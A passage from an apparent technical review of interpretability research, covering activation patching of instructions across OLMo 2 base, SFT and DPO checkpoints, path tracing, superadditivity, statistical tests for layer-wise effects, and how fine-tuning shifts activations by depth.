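| Sarcasm | (10, 14) 0.10; 10 alone 0.08 | 0.00 | 10 alone 0.01 |

Implicature and object counting gained 0.00 at every stage.

On the four contrastive tasks, the best layers change mostly at SFT. For antonyms, none of the base model's ten best patches is among the SFT model's ten best, but nine of the SFT model's ten remain after DPO. The overlaps are 0 and 6 for comparatives, 1 and 7 for colour, and 2 and 7 for flying. Two random lists of ten patches out of 136 would share 0.7 on average, so the base and SFT lists overlap about as much as expected by chance. Ties near the bottom of the lists make the counts approximate, but the difference between the two stages is large. SFT and DPO each started from the previous model's weights, so that alone doesn't explain why DPO preserved so many more of the best patches than SFT did.

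The best layer to patch rises from 1 to 3 for antonyms but falls from 1 to 0 for comparatives, so the instruction doesn't move in a consistent direction. Even the move to layer 3 is uncertain, because patching layer 0 alone in the SFT model gains 0.13, compared with 0.14 for layer 3. With 100 prompts, that difference means little. If the gain of 0.14 came from 14 prompts on which the answer jumped from far down the list to first place, its standard error would be about 0.035. It would be safer to say that the effect for antonyms moved from layer 1 to layers 0 and 3.

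The colour task gives better evidence of a change. In the base model, eight of the ten best patches include layer 6, and patching layer 6 alone gains 0.11. After SFT, only one of the ten best includes layer 6, no single layer gains more than 0.08, and the best patches combine an early layer with one between 11 and 14. With three layers patched, the SFT model reaches 0.18 and the base model 0.16. The SFT model can therefore use the full stop's activations about as well as the base model, but it needs them patched in at more than one depth.

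For flying, metaphor and sarcasm, the gain shrinks sharply after SFT. The instruction may have become less usable at the full stop, or the SFT model may already rank the right answer so highly without an instruction that a patch can't raise it much. Checking the second explanation requires the answer's rank in the bare and full runs as well as the gain. The SFT model may also take the instruction from another token, which patches at the full stop alone would miss.

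In the base model, patching layer 1 alone and patching the pair (1, 14) work best for both antonyms and comparatives. The SFT model's best patches for the two tasks also overlap. We would expect this overlap if the patch partly conveys something common to both instructions, such as the request for a single word.

### Rank and logit disagree in the 7B model

In the 7B model, the best-ranked pairs move less for the contrastive tasks. For antonyms, (7, 18) is the best pair in the base model and ties for best in the SFT model, but after DPO the best is (8, 26). For flying, the best pair moves from (0, 11) to (0, 13) and stays there. Comparatives change more, from pairs such as (3, 18) and (7, 10) to (6, 8) and then (6, 9). Colour never gains more than 0.02.

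Much larger moves appear in the logits for the BIG-bench tasks, as this table of the best patches shows:

| Task (7B) | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Logit | (2, 13) 1.18 | (15, 16) 3.74 | (14, 30) 4.47 |
| Sarcasm | Rank | (7, 19) 0.09 | (3, 11) 0.14 | (15, 19) 0.07 |
| Metaphor | Logit | (0, 2) 0.55 | (15, 24) 2.60 | (14, 15) 4.11 |
| Metaphor | Rank | (6, 11) 0.05 | (6, 28) 0.04 | (13, 15) 0.03 |
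| Implicature | Logit | (1, 2) 0.50 | (12, 26) 1.27 | (12, 26) 2.17 |
| Implicature | Rank | (3, 6) 0.01 | (21, 24) 0.01 | (21, 24) 0.01 |
| Object counting | Logit | Run failed | (1, 25) 0.79 | (14, 27) 1.72 |
| Object counting | Rank | Run failed | 0.00 | (0, 12) 0.01 |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues print figures for object counting in the 7B base model, but these repeat the DPO values. A model error stopped the base model's run, so the figures are not evidence about that model.

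Measured by logit, the sarcasm instruction moves from layer 2 to layer 15 at SFT and then to layer 14 at DPO. All ten of the SFT model's best patches include layer 15. Measured by rank, the best SFT patches are (3, 11) and (8, 10), and none of the top ten includes layer 15. That top ten ends in a tie at 0.10, so layer 15 may have done nearly as well, but someone reading only the rank results would not pick it. For metaphors, the move happens at SFT when measured by logit but at DPO when measured by rank.

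Some of the logit gains are probably unrelated to the instruction. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 7B model, the highest logit gain rises in all eight tasks, while the highest rank gain rises in only three and falls in four. Generally larger logits after DPO would explain this.

The 1B model has clearer examples. In the base model, a patch at layers 2 and 5 raises the correct answer's logit in object counting by 8.72, the largest gain in any 1B result for one or two layers, but the gain in reciprocal rank is 0.00. Either nearly all logits rose together or the answer moved up but still ranked very low. For antonyms in the same model, every patch lowers the answer's logit by at least 5.42, but some raise its reciprocal rank by up to 0.16, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen even more. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models,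 warns that patching can produce activations unlike those of an ordinary run. The filler's patched activation is plausibly one of these, since it comes from a full stop that followed a now-missing instruction.

The logit results for the four contrastive tasks have another problem. Patching layer 15 alone should have no effect, and it has almost none in the BIG-bench logits and the rank results. But on the flying task, it lowers the 1B base model's logit for the answer by 0.74. The contrastive logits may have come from a somewhat different procedure, and they deserve little weight.

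The large moves in the 7B model therefore remain unconfirmed. The logit of the correct letter minus that of the wrong one would be a better test for sarcasm, because both existing measures improve when the model is made to expect any letter, right or wrong.

### Decodable at every stage

To test whether the instructions could also be decoded at the full stop, Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe on the activations of the final token. The probe identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in every task cluster, in both the base and post-trained models. Some clusters overlapped in two-dimensional plots, including those for antonyms and comparatives, so the separation depends on directions the plots leave out.

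As with Laubrock's authorship probes, the score may reflect only vocabulary, since most rewordings of the antonym instruction probably contain "antonym" or "opposite". It is also too close to its maximum to show whether decoding peaks at a different layer after SFT.

In both the 1B base model and the SFT model, a probe can detect that the instruction asks for a colour. Patching layer 6 helps the base model name one, but in the SFT model, patching that layer alone no longer has a distinctive effect. Comparing only probe accuracy would therefore show no change between the checkpoints.

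### Superadditivity

Bigoulaeva and colleagues noticed that two layers often help more together than the sum of their separate effects. If *f* is the gain from a patch, layers *i* and *j* are superadditive when:

$$f(i, j) > f(i) + f(j)$$

The flying task in the 1B base model is the clearest example. Patching layers 4 and 8 together gains 0.17, but patching any single layer gains at most 0.05, so a search of single layers would have found almost nothing.

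The pattern is far from universal. For colour in the base model, layers 6 and 7 gain 0.11 and 0.10 alone but only 0.14 together. For antonyms in the DPO model, layers 0 and 3 gain 0.10 and 0.11 alone but only 0.07 together. Equality also satisfies the paper's formal criterion, so any pair that includes layer 15 meets it automatically, because that layer contributes zero. The paper's t-tests can't establish whether the pattern holds, because they appear to compare a proportion with 50 instead of 0.5.

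Tracing a two-layer patch through the model helps explain both outcomes. After the patch at layer 4, the query positions can read the full stop's activation in layers 5 to 8. Those layers also process the filler position, but it cannot attend to the instruction's words, as the real full stop could. The patch at layer 8 then replaces the result with the full stop's real activation at that layer, which the query positions read from layer 9 onwards. If they need both versions, neither patch will work alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a case to an AND gate, a circuit that gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, and warn that denoising one input at a time will miss it.

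But the second patch also overwrites what the first one left at the filler position. Once layer 7 is patched, the patch at layer 6 can affect the output only through what the query positions read from the filler position during layer 7. If either patch alone can supply the same information, using both will add little. There is no general reason to expect the effects of two patches at one position to add up.

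Reciprocal rank can create superadditivity by itself. Suppose "cold" starts in 100th place, and either of two patches alone adds 2 to its logit, lifting it to 20th and raising its reciprocal rank by 0.04. Together the patches add 4, lifting it to 2nd and raising its reciprocal rank by 0.49. The effects on the logit are additive, but the gain in reciprocal rank is about six times the sum of the separate gains.

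Heimersheim and Nanda find that most patching effects roughly add up in logits, so logits are a fairer measure. But the published logit averages include cases where patching two layers together has much less effect than the sum of their separate effects. For implicature in the 1B base model, patching layers 0 and 1 separately raises the logit by 0.93 and 0.98, and patching both raises it by 1.02.

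Bigoulaeva and colleagues present superadditivity as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts along linear directions. The challenge seems weak, because a model can store an instruction along a linear direction and still process it nonlinearly in later layers. There is better support for their practical warning that scoring one layer at a time can undervalue a layer that matters only in combination with others. A researcher comparing checkpoints with a single-layer search could therefore conclude that a task had disappeared when it had only spread over two layers.

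### Tracing paths to the answer

To see how the model uses the instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that splits one run of the model into many separate routes from an input token to the output, without changing any activations.

The main obstacle is that a feed-forward network is nonlinear. For one particular input, however, it behaves like a matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x) = W_2 D_x W_1 x$$

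If φ sets negative numbers to zero and W₁x is (3, −2), the result is (3, 0), the same as multiplying W₁x by a diagonal matrix D with entries 1 and 0. Holding D at its values from the run makes the network linear, and a similar method works for normalisation. The attention weights also keep their values from the run.

Each layer is then a sum of linear routes. Information can stay at its position or move through one of *H* attention heads, and in either case it can pass through the feed-forward network or skip it. This gives 2(*H* + 1) routes per layer. With 16 heads, there are 34 routes per layer and about 3 × 10²⁴ through 16 layers. To limit this number, Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed each head only to the token it attended to most (*k* = 1), and in further runs to the top two or three tokens.

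A path *P* from token *tᵢ* contributes the logits W_U P W_E *tᵢ*, where W_E turns the token into its starting vector and W_U turns the final vector into logits. A path counts as high-ranking if the correct answer is among roughly the top 100 tokens in those logits. Among the positions examined, the last token of the instruction usually had the most high-ranking paths, even though earlier tokens should have more paths overall because they can send information to more places.

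Two exceptions fit the idea that the model summarises the instruction as soon as it can. The flying instruction has two sentences, and the second only says to print "yes" or "no". The full stop after the first sentence had the most high-ranking paths. For antonyms, the token before the full stop had more high-ranking paths than the full stop itself in every model that Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran with *k* above 1. That token is the end of the word "antonym", which seems enough to explain the result, though they suggest the reason is that the antonym task is more open-ended.

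The comparison between tokens is rather narrow. The plots of each token's share of the paths start at position 7, which in the antonym prompt is the token just before the full stop, so they leave out the instruction's earlier tokens. The method also credits each path to the token where it starts, so information that attention moves from "antonym" to the full stop belongs to a path from "antonym". Paths from the full stop start from its own vector, which is the same for every instruction. The instruction can change only the attention weights and the matrices D along those paths.

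### Do instructions select circuits?

That last point is close to the main conclusion of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who describe instructions as "circuit selectors". They argue that early layers process different instructions in nearly the same way, and that the resulting activation determines which attention heads later layers use. They recorded which heads appeared on high-ranking paths from the full stop, then compared the antonym and comparative tasks using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one.

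| Layers (1B) | *k* | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 6–9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 10–15 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0–2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 6–9 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10–15 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first three layers use mostly the same heads for both tasks, as they must if the conclusion is right. In layers 6 to 9, the two tasks share fewer heads after SFT than in the base model, and DPO changes little. This supports Bigoulaeva and colleagues' further claim that base models already form the summaries but need instruction tuning before the summaries can select circuits.

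The evidence is mixed in layers 10 to 15. With *k* = 2, the base model's heads differ more between the tasks than those of either post-trained model, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also note that the layers with the most consistent head activity tend to appear in their best patches. They cite layers 14 and 15 for antonyms after SFT. But patching layer 15 alone does not change the answer's rank, so it appears among the best patches because of the layer paired with it.

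These results don't show that the summary causes the difference in heads, because no heads were switched off and no summary was moved between prompts. One could test this by copying the activations at the comparative prompt's full stop into the antonym prompt and checking whether the later heads change to the comparative pattern.

Memory limits restricted the path tracing to the 1B models. All the results come from one model family and from short, simple instructions that end before the query begins. When instruction and query are mixed, as they often are in real requests, there may be no single token at which the model has processed the whole instruction but none of the query.

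## Testing differences layer by layer

Probe scores and patching gains at every layer vary somewhat with the set of prompts used. Statistical tests assess whether a difference between two classes, layers or checkpoints is larger than this variation would explain. The same tests work for decoding, patching and drift, because researchers can measure each with one number per prompt: a score along a direction, a gain in reciprocal rank, and a distance between two activations, respectively.

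### One layer at one position

Take the mean-difference direction at one layer and one token position, and score *n* held-out prompts of each class along it. The two-sample t-test compares the gap between the class means with the spread within the classes:

$$d = \frac{\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}, \qquad t = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

Here *s̄* is a class's mean score, and the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two class means, measured in pooled standard deviations. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, and a *d* of 2 to an AUROC of 0.92.

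At a fixed *d*, *t* grows with the number of prompts:

| Prompts per class | *d* | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 800 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.00007 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 | below 10⁻²² |

The classes overlap just as much in the last row as in the first. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't show that a layer separates the classes well, and p-values from two checkpoints are hard to compare if the researcher used more prompts for one of them.

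Contrastive prompts come in pairs, which calls for a different test. Suppose that a researcher scores the last token of the prompt, after the model has read the adjective (the numbers are invented):

| Adjective | hot | small | fast | old | bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym prompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Comparative prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Difference δ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The means are 6.2 and 5.0. The two-sample test gives *d* = 0.38 and *t* = 0.6, because the adjectives differ far more from one another than the two instructions do. The paired test uses only the differences:

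$$t = \frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta / \sqrt{n}}$$

This gives *t* = 6.0. The corresponding effect size, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is 2.7. The same data also gave an effect size of 0.38, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

The paired formula also works for comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts, with δ as the SFT model's value minus the base model's. However, testing drift against zero is useless because drift is a distance. It cannot be negative, and almost any change in the weights makes it positive, so every layer would pass the test.

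Both tests assume that the items are independent. At the instruction-final token, the model has not yet read the adjective, so 100 adjectives after one instruction give the same activation 100 times. The number of independent items at that token is the number of rewordings of the instruction. Counting each activation four times would double *t* without adding information. For the same reason, Laubrock resampled each human text and its AI counterparts as one unit.

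The direction cannot be tested on the prompts used to fit it. Suppose activations have 2,048 independent dimensions of equal variance, and a researcher randomly assigns 100 prompts to two classes of 50. The mean-difference direction fitted to these prompts will separate them with a *d* of about 9 and a *t* of about 45. Real activations vary along fewer dimensions, so the inflation would be smaller but still large.

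### Hundreds of tests at once

Searching 32 layers and 10 token positions takes 320 tests. If the concept made no difference anywhere, about 16 of them would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. These false positives would probably cluster, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. One unlucky sample of prompts could make eight layers in a row significant, which would look like a real band of layers on a plot.

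The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so only p-values below 0.00016 count as significant. Holm's method is never stricter. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1), and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit, counting only the earlier ones as significant. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

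The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. With *m* tests, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then accepts the results with the *k* smallest p-values. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, to 5%. The limit holds if the tests are independent or have some forms of positive dependence. Tests on neighbouring layers often have such dependence, but not always.

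An invented search over eight layers shows the difference:

| Layer | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, layers 3 to 8 are significant. Only layers 4 and 5 remain significant under Holm, and layers 3 to 7 do under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is the better choice for claiming that one particular layer matters. Benjamini-Hochberg may be adequate for mapping where an effect occurs, if a few false positives are tolerable. Because the first significant layer depends on the correction method, it is a poor measure of onset unless both checkpoints are tested with the same method and the same number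 of prompts.

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) completed 300 factual queries with either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer, then measured how much of the answer token's attention went to the words that determine the right answer. The share averaged 0.60 to 0.65 with correct answers and 0.42 to 0.46 with incorrect ones. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the layers of each model, the difference was significant in 15 to 39 layers per model, in models with 16 to 40 layers. These results concern attention and don't show where the distinction can be decoded or changed.

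Marín used the Mann-Whitney test, which replaces the scores with their ranks so that a few extreme values can't dominate the result. Its statistic *U*, divided by the number of possible pairs between the two classes, is the AUROC. Marín reports this ratio as the rank-biserial correlation, but that correlation is 2 × AUROC − 1, so a reported value of 0.5 looks like a moderate correlation when it means no effect. The test also doesn't use the pairing of each correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same query, which usually makes it less sensitive.

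A permutation test accounts for the dependence between layers. The researcher shuffles the class labels among the prompts, gives each prompt the same new label at every layer and position, recomputes all 320 values of *t*, and records the largest absolute value. After a few thousand shuffles, an observed *t* is significant if its absolute value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each prompt's activations stay together, so neighbouring layers remain as similar as they were. For contrastive pairs, the researcher instead selects pairs at random and flips the sign of their differences at every layer and position.

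The permutation test estimates its threshold from the data, and this threshold can be much lower than Bonferroni's. With many prompts, Bonferroni requires a *t* of about 3.8 for 320 tests. If results were perfectly correlated across all 32 layers, there would effectively be only ten tests, and a *t* of about 2.8 would be enough.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...*, used a permutation test of this kind across token positions. The 7B model they studied reasons at length before answering and sometimes never finishes on hard mathematics problems. They used a probe on the layer 16 activations to try to predict whether the model would finish. They compared the probe's predictions after 50 to 300 tokens of reasoning with those of a classifier that used only features of the output, such as repetition and next-token uncertainty.

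The activation probe did better at eight of nine positions, with a mean advantage of 0.035 in AUROC. All nine positions came from the same 200 problems, so Oladri and colleagues swapped the labels of the two classifiers at all positions together and obtained a p-value of 0.063. If the positions were independent, a split this uneven would have a p-value of 0.04.

That number may reflect the design of the test more than the strength of the signal. To test single positions, they divided the problems into five cross-validation folds and swapped the two classifiers' results one whole fold at a time. Five folds allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, and no single position could have reached 0.05, however good the probe was. If the combined test also swapped whole folds, 0.063 is the smallest value it could have given, and it means only that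 all five folds favoured the activation probe. Swapping the scores problem by problem would provide 200 units instead of five.

### Testing for a shift between checkpoints

Suppose that the patching gain at layer 8 averages 0.10 in the base model and 0.14 in the SFT model, each with a standard error of 0.06. The values of *t* are 1.7 and 2.3, so the gain is significant only in the SFT model. A claim that SFT brought the concept to layer 8 requires a test of the change itself, which is only 0.04. If the two estimates were independent, the change would have a standard error of 0.085 and a *t* of 0.5. If both models were tested on the same prompts and their gains had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.06 and *t* would be 0.7. Neither result gives any reason to believe that the gain changed.

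Even a well-established change at one layer doesn't show that the concept moved, since training may have strengthened it everywhere. In this invented example, the gain at layer 4 doubles in both versions of the SFT model:

| | Base | SFT, stronger everywhere | SFT, moved to an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer 12 minus layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

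The bottom row tells the two cases apart. What has to change is the difference between layers, which statisticians call an interaction between layer and checkpoint. With *g* for the gain on prompt *i*, each prompt contributes one number:

$$I_i = \left(g_{i,12}^{\mathrm{SFT}} - g_{i,4}^{\mathrm{SFT}}\right) - \left(g_{i,12}^{\mathrm{base}} - g_{i,4}^{\mathrm{base}}\right), \qquad t = \frac{\bar I}{s_I/\sqrt{n}}$$

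The mean of *I* is 0 when the gain rises equally at both layers and −0.20 when the gain moves from one layer to the other. The researcher must run both checkpoints on the same prompts and choose the two layers in advance or using separate prompts.

A permutation test extends this to all layers. For each prompt and checkpoint, the test subtracts the curve's average over layers, which removes any uniform strengthening. It then subtracts the base curve from the SFT curve for each prompt and randomly flips the sign of each whole difference curve. As before, taking the largest absolute *t* over the layers corrects for the number of layers.

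An interaction does not necessarily mean that the concept has moved between layers. If SFT doubled every gain, layer 4 would go from 0.10 to 0.20 and layer 12 from 0.20 to 0.40. The mean of *I* would be 0.10, although the relative importance of the layers had not changed. Scores along a direction have the same problem if training makes all activations longer, and an AUROC near 1 may not show an increase because it has almost no room to rise. A second test, of the peak layer itself, is therefore needed.

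A bootstrap gives an interval for the change in peak layer:

1. Draw *n* prompts at random from the *n* available, with replacement, and use the same draw for both checkpoints and every layer.
2. Recompute both curves, find their peaks, and subtract the base model's peak layer from the SFT model's.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the changes is the interval.

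The antonym results from OLMo 2 1B show how wide such an interval can be. In the SFT model, patching layer 3 alone gained 0.14 and patching layer 0 alone gained 0.13. If these gains came from 14 and 13 of the 100 prompts, each with a gain of about 1, and ten prompts were in both groups, layer 0 would have the larger gain in about 28% of the resamples, and the two layers would tie in another 14%. If the base model's peak also stayed at layer 1 in every resample, the interval for the change would run from −1 to +2, and the data could not establish whether the peak moved to an earlier or later layer.

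A peak can be just as uncertain within one model. Oladri and colleagues searched all 28 layers and found the highest AUROC, 0.608, at layer 20. Layer 21 reached 0.606, and both layers' scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.07 across folds. When layers score this similarly, the bootstrap interval becomes unreliable, and a plot of how often each layer scores highest is more informative than the interval's two ends.

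Resampling can also leak training data into the test set if the researcher refits the probe each time, because copies of one prompt can land in both sets. This raises the test score. The researcher can avoid the leak by keeping all copies of a prompt in the same set, or by keeping the probes fixed and resampling only the test prompts. With fixed probes, however, the confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from training them.

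All these tests treat the prompts as the sample, and each released checkpoint comes from a single training run. A narrow interval can show that the peak differs between two particular checkpoints, but a claim about SFT in general requires several runs or several model families.

### Recalculating the superadditivity tests

*Patches of Nonlinearity* uses t-tests to study how changing activations affects the model's answer. For each task and checkpoint, Bigoulaeva and colleagues took the ten best patches and scored each of 100 prompts 1 if the joint gain was at least the sum of the separate gains, and 0 otherwise. One-sample t-tests on these scores gave near-zero p-values, which they took as evidence that superadditivity holds significantly across samples.

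If a share *p* of the 100 scores are 1, a test against a reference value μ₀ gives:

$$t = \frac{p - \mu_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/99}}$$

To show that the inequality holds more often than not, μ₀ should be 0.5. The printed values match a μ₀ of 50:

| Share of prompts where the inequality holds | *t* against 50, as printed | *t* against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4,999 | −49.0 |
| 39% | −1,012 | −2.2 |
| 50% | −985 | 0.0 |
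| 57% | −993 | 1.4 |
| 88% | −1,504 | 11.6 |
| 99% | −4,901 | 49.0 |

The test probably compared a proportion, which lies between 0 and 1, with 50, which is a percentage. Any possible share then gives a *t* of −985 or lower, so every patch looks overwhelmingly significant. *t* is negative only because every proportion is below 50.

When all 100 scores agree, the standard error is zero and the tables print minus infinity, whether the inequality always held or never did. For example, patching layer 3 alone in the 1B base model raises the correct answer's logit in object counting by 8.16 on average. The tables pair this layer with itself, so the inequality requires the gain to be at least twice itself, which is true only when the patch fails to help. Because the average gain is positive, minus infinity here must mean that the inequality never held.

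The printed *t* and p-value are precise enough to recover nearly every share, which allows a new test against 0.5. The tables list 120 patches for the four contrastive tasks and three checkpoints of the 1B model. Of these, 13 are single layers and 11 include layer 15, the top layer. Among the remaining 96 pairs, the inequality holds significantly more than half the time in 69, significantly less than half in 7, and does not differ significantly from half in 20. After Holm's correction for 96 tests, these counts are 65, 2 and 29.

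The flying task changes most. In the 1B base model, layers 4 and 8 gave the clearest superadditive effect on average, but the inequality holds in only 57% of prompts (*t* = 1.4). In the SFT model, the best pair for the same task, layers 3 and 7, meets the inequality in 39% of prompts, significantly less than half. The average can still be superadditive if a minority of prompts improve greatly.

Some pairs of layers fail the inequality on almost every prompt. For the metaphor task in the 1B base model, layers 1 and 13 satisfy it on 1% of prompts. Together they raise the answer's logit by 4.86, slightly less than the 4.96 from layer 1 alone.

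Even with a corrected reference value, the 65 positive results do not establish superadditivity, because the inequality counts ties as successes. If two layers have no effect on the answer's rank, separately or together, their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, and the prompt scores 1. A pair of layers with no effect on any prompt would therefore reach 100%, so 50% is not the score to expect without superadditivity.

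Two examples from the antonym task show how misleading this can be. In the SFT model, layers 3 and 14 meet the inequality in 88% of prompts, but together they gain 0.14, the same as layer 3 alone. In the DPO model, layers 0 and 3 meet it in 67% of prompts, with a *t* of 3.6, but on average they gain less together than either does alone.

The test's design almost guarantees ties in the pairs with layer 15. In seven of the 11 pairs, the inequality holds for every prompt, and in the other four it holds for 92% to 99% of prompts. Small numerical differences between runs could explain the exceptions.

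Bigoulaeva and colleagues also chose the pairs and tested them on the same prompts. Choosing the pairs with the highest joint gain favours those whose joint gain was overestimated by chance, but it doesn't inflate the separate gains in the same way. If 136 independent patches all had a true gain of 0.05, measured with a standard error of 0.02, the best would appear to gain about 0.10. Real patches overlap, so their measured gains vary together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. For the BIG-bench tasks, the tested pairs are the best by logit, although the paper describes selecting them by rank.

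Picking the layer with the largest effect matters less when that effect is very large. Marín read a prediction off each layer, computed the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the correct and incorrect answers, and tested that share against 0.5 at the layer where it was lowest. In LLaMA-2 13B, with the incorrect answer in place, the lowest mean over 300 queries was 0.08. A share between 0 and 1 with that mean has a standard error of at most about 0.016 over 300 queries, so the result is more than 26 standard errors below 0.5, and searching 40 layers could not produce it by chance. The best gains on the contrastive tasks in OLMo 2 1B range from only 0.04 to 0.17, so selection matters more there.

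A better test of superadditivity would use the size of the excess for each prompt:

$$e_i = f_i(a,b) - f_i(a) - f_i(b)$$

Ties then contribute zero. The researcher would choose the pairs using half the prompts, test the mean excess on the other half, and use Holm's method to correct for the number of pairs. The right answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer would be a safer measure than reciprocal rank, which can make additive effects look superadditive.

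The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Its record in the ACL Anthology lists no correction, but the record would not necessarily show a change to the tables in the conference version.

The layer rankings do not depend on these tests, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues ranked the patches by average gain. The tests therefore do not change the strength of the evidence that the best layers for the contrastive tasks changed more at SFT than at DPO. Estimating the uncertainty of that evidence would require the gains for each prompt in all three checkpoints, which would allow both the interaction test and the bootstrap.

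## How far supervised fine-tuning moves activations at each depth

Drift is the difference between two checkpoints' activations on the same text. Researchers can measure it at every depth without labels or contrastive pairs, but they can learn little about any particular concept from drift alone. Nearly all the evidence in this section concerns drift.

### Three measures and what they miss

Let *bᵢ* and *sᵢ* be the activations of text *i* at one layer of the base and SFT models, averaged over the text's token positions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare them in three ways. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied harmfulness and refusal.)

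$$\mathrm{cosine} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{b_i \cdot s_i}{\lVert b_i\rVert \lVert s_i\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{mean\ shift} = \lVert \bar s - \bar b \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_s^2)}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if every activation keeps its direction. The mean shift is the distance between the two models' average activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges the texts relative to one another. To compute it, researchers subtract the average activation from each activation, then make a table for each model of the dot products between the activations for every pair of texts. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

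In this invented example, the base activations of four texts are (10, 2), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −2).

| Change made by SFT | Cosine | Mean shift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (0, 10) to every activation | 0.71 | 10 | 1 |
| Doubles every activation | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Changes the second numbers to −1, 2, −2 and 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, SFT has rearranged the texts along the only dimension that distinguishes them. The cosine similarity barely falls because all the activations share a large first number, and the mean shift is zero because the average stays the same. CKA detects this change but misses the other two changes. It would also miss a rotation of all the activations, although a rotation would disrupt the model if the layers above didn't adapt to it.

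The mean shift also depends on the norm of the activations. If the norm is ten times as large in late layers as in early ones, the same proportional change produces a mean shift ten times as large.

Fine-tuning can move activations and also rearrange them relative to one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports both changes under SFT in the activations of entities left out of the training data. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models and compared successive checkpoints. The average activation moved early in training and soon settled, but the shape of the cloud of activations, measured by the loops its points form, kept changing.

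### Late layers drift most in OLMo 2

Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared the base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B parameters. Their seven test sets included school mathematics, instructions, code and encyclopedia text.

In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the top. The mean shift stayed below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 within the last five. Zhao, Gong and colleagues conclude that the layers between 20% and 80% of the depth are stable and that the final layers are highly sensitive.

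However, the bottom fifth of the 32B model is as stable as the middle, with CKA also above 0.98. A final CKA of 0.94 means that the two models still arrange the texts in much the same way. Some of the sharper jump in the mean shift may come from the activations growing longer. Zhao, Gong and colleagues find that the largest singular value of the activation matrix, which grows with the activations' length, rises steeply in the last fifth of both the base and the SFT models. Dividing the shift by the length of the base model's average activation would show how much of the jump remains.

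SFT trains the model to predict different tokens, so we should expect its effects to be easiest to see in the late layers, where the model forms its prediction. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's output. In the 32B model, accuracy stayed below 5% through the first 50 layers, then climbed above 60% on MMLU in the last 14.

### Does late drift come from larger weight updates?

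Activations in late layers might also drift more because training changes those layers' weights more. Training computes updates backwards from the output, and the signal can weaken before it reaches the early layers. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B themselves, the attention weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

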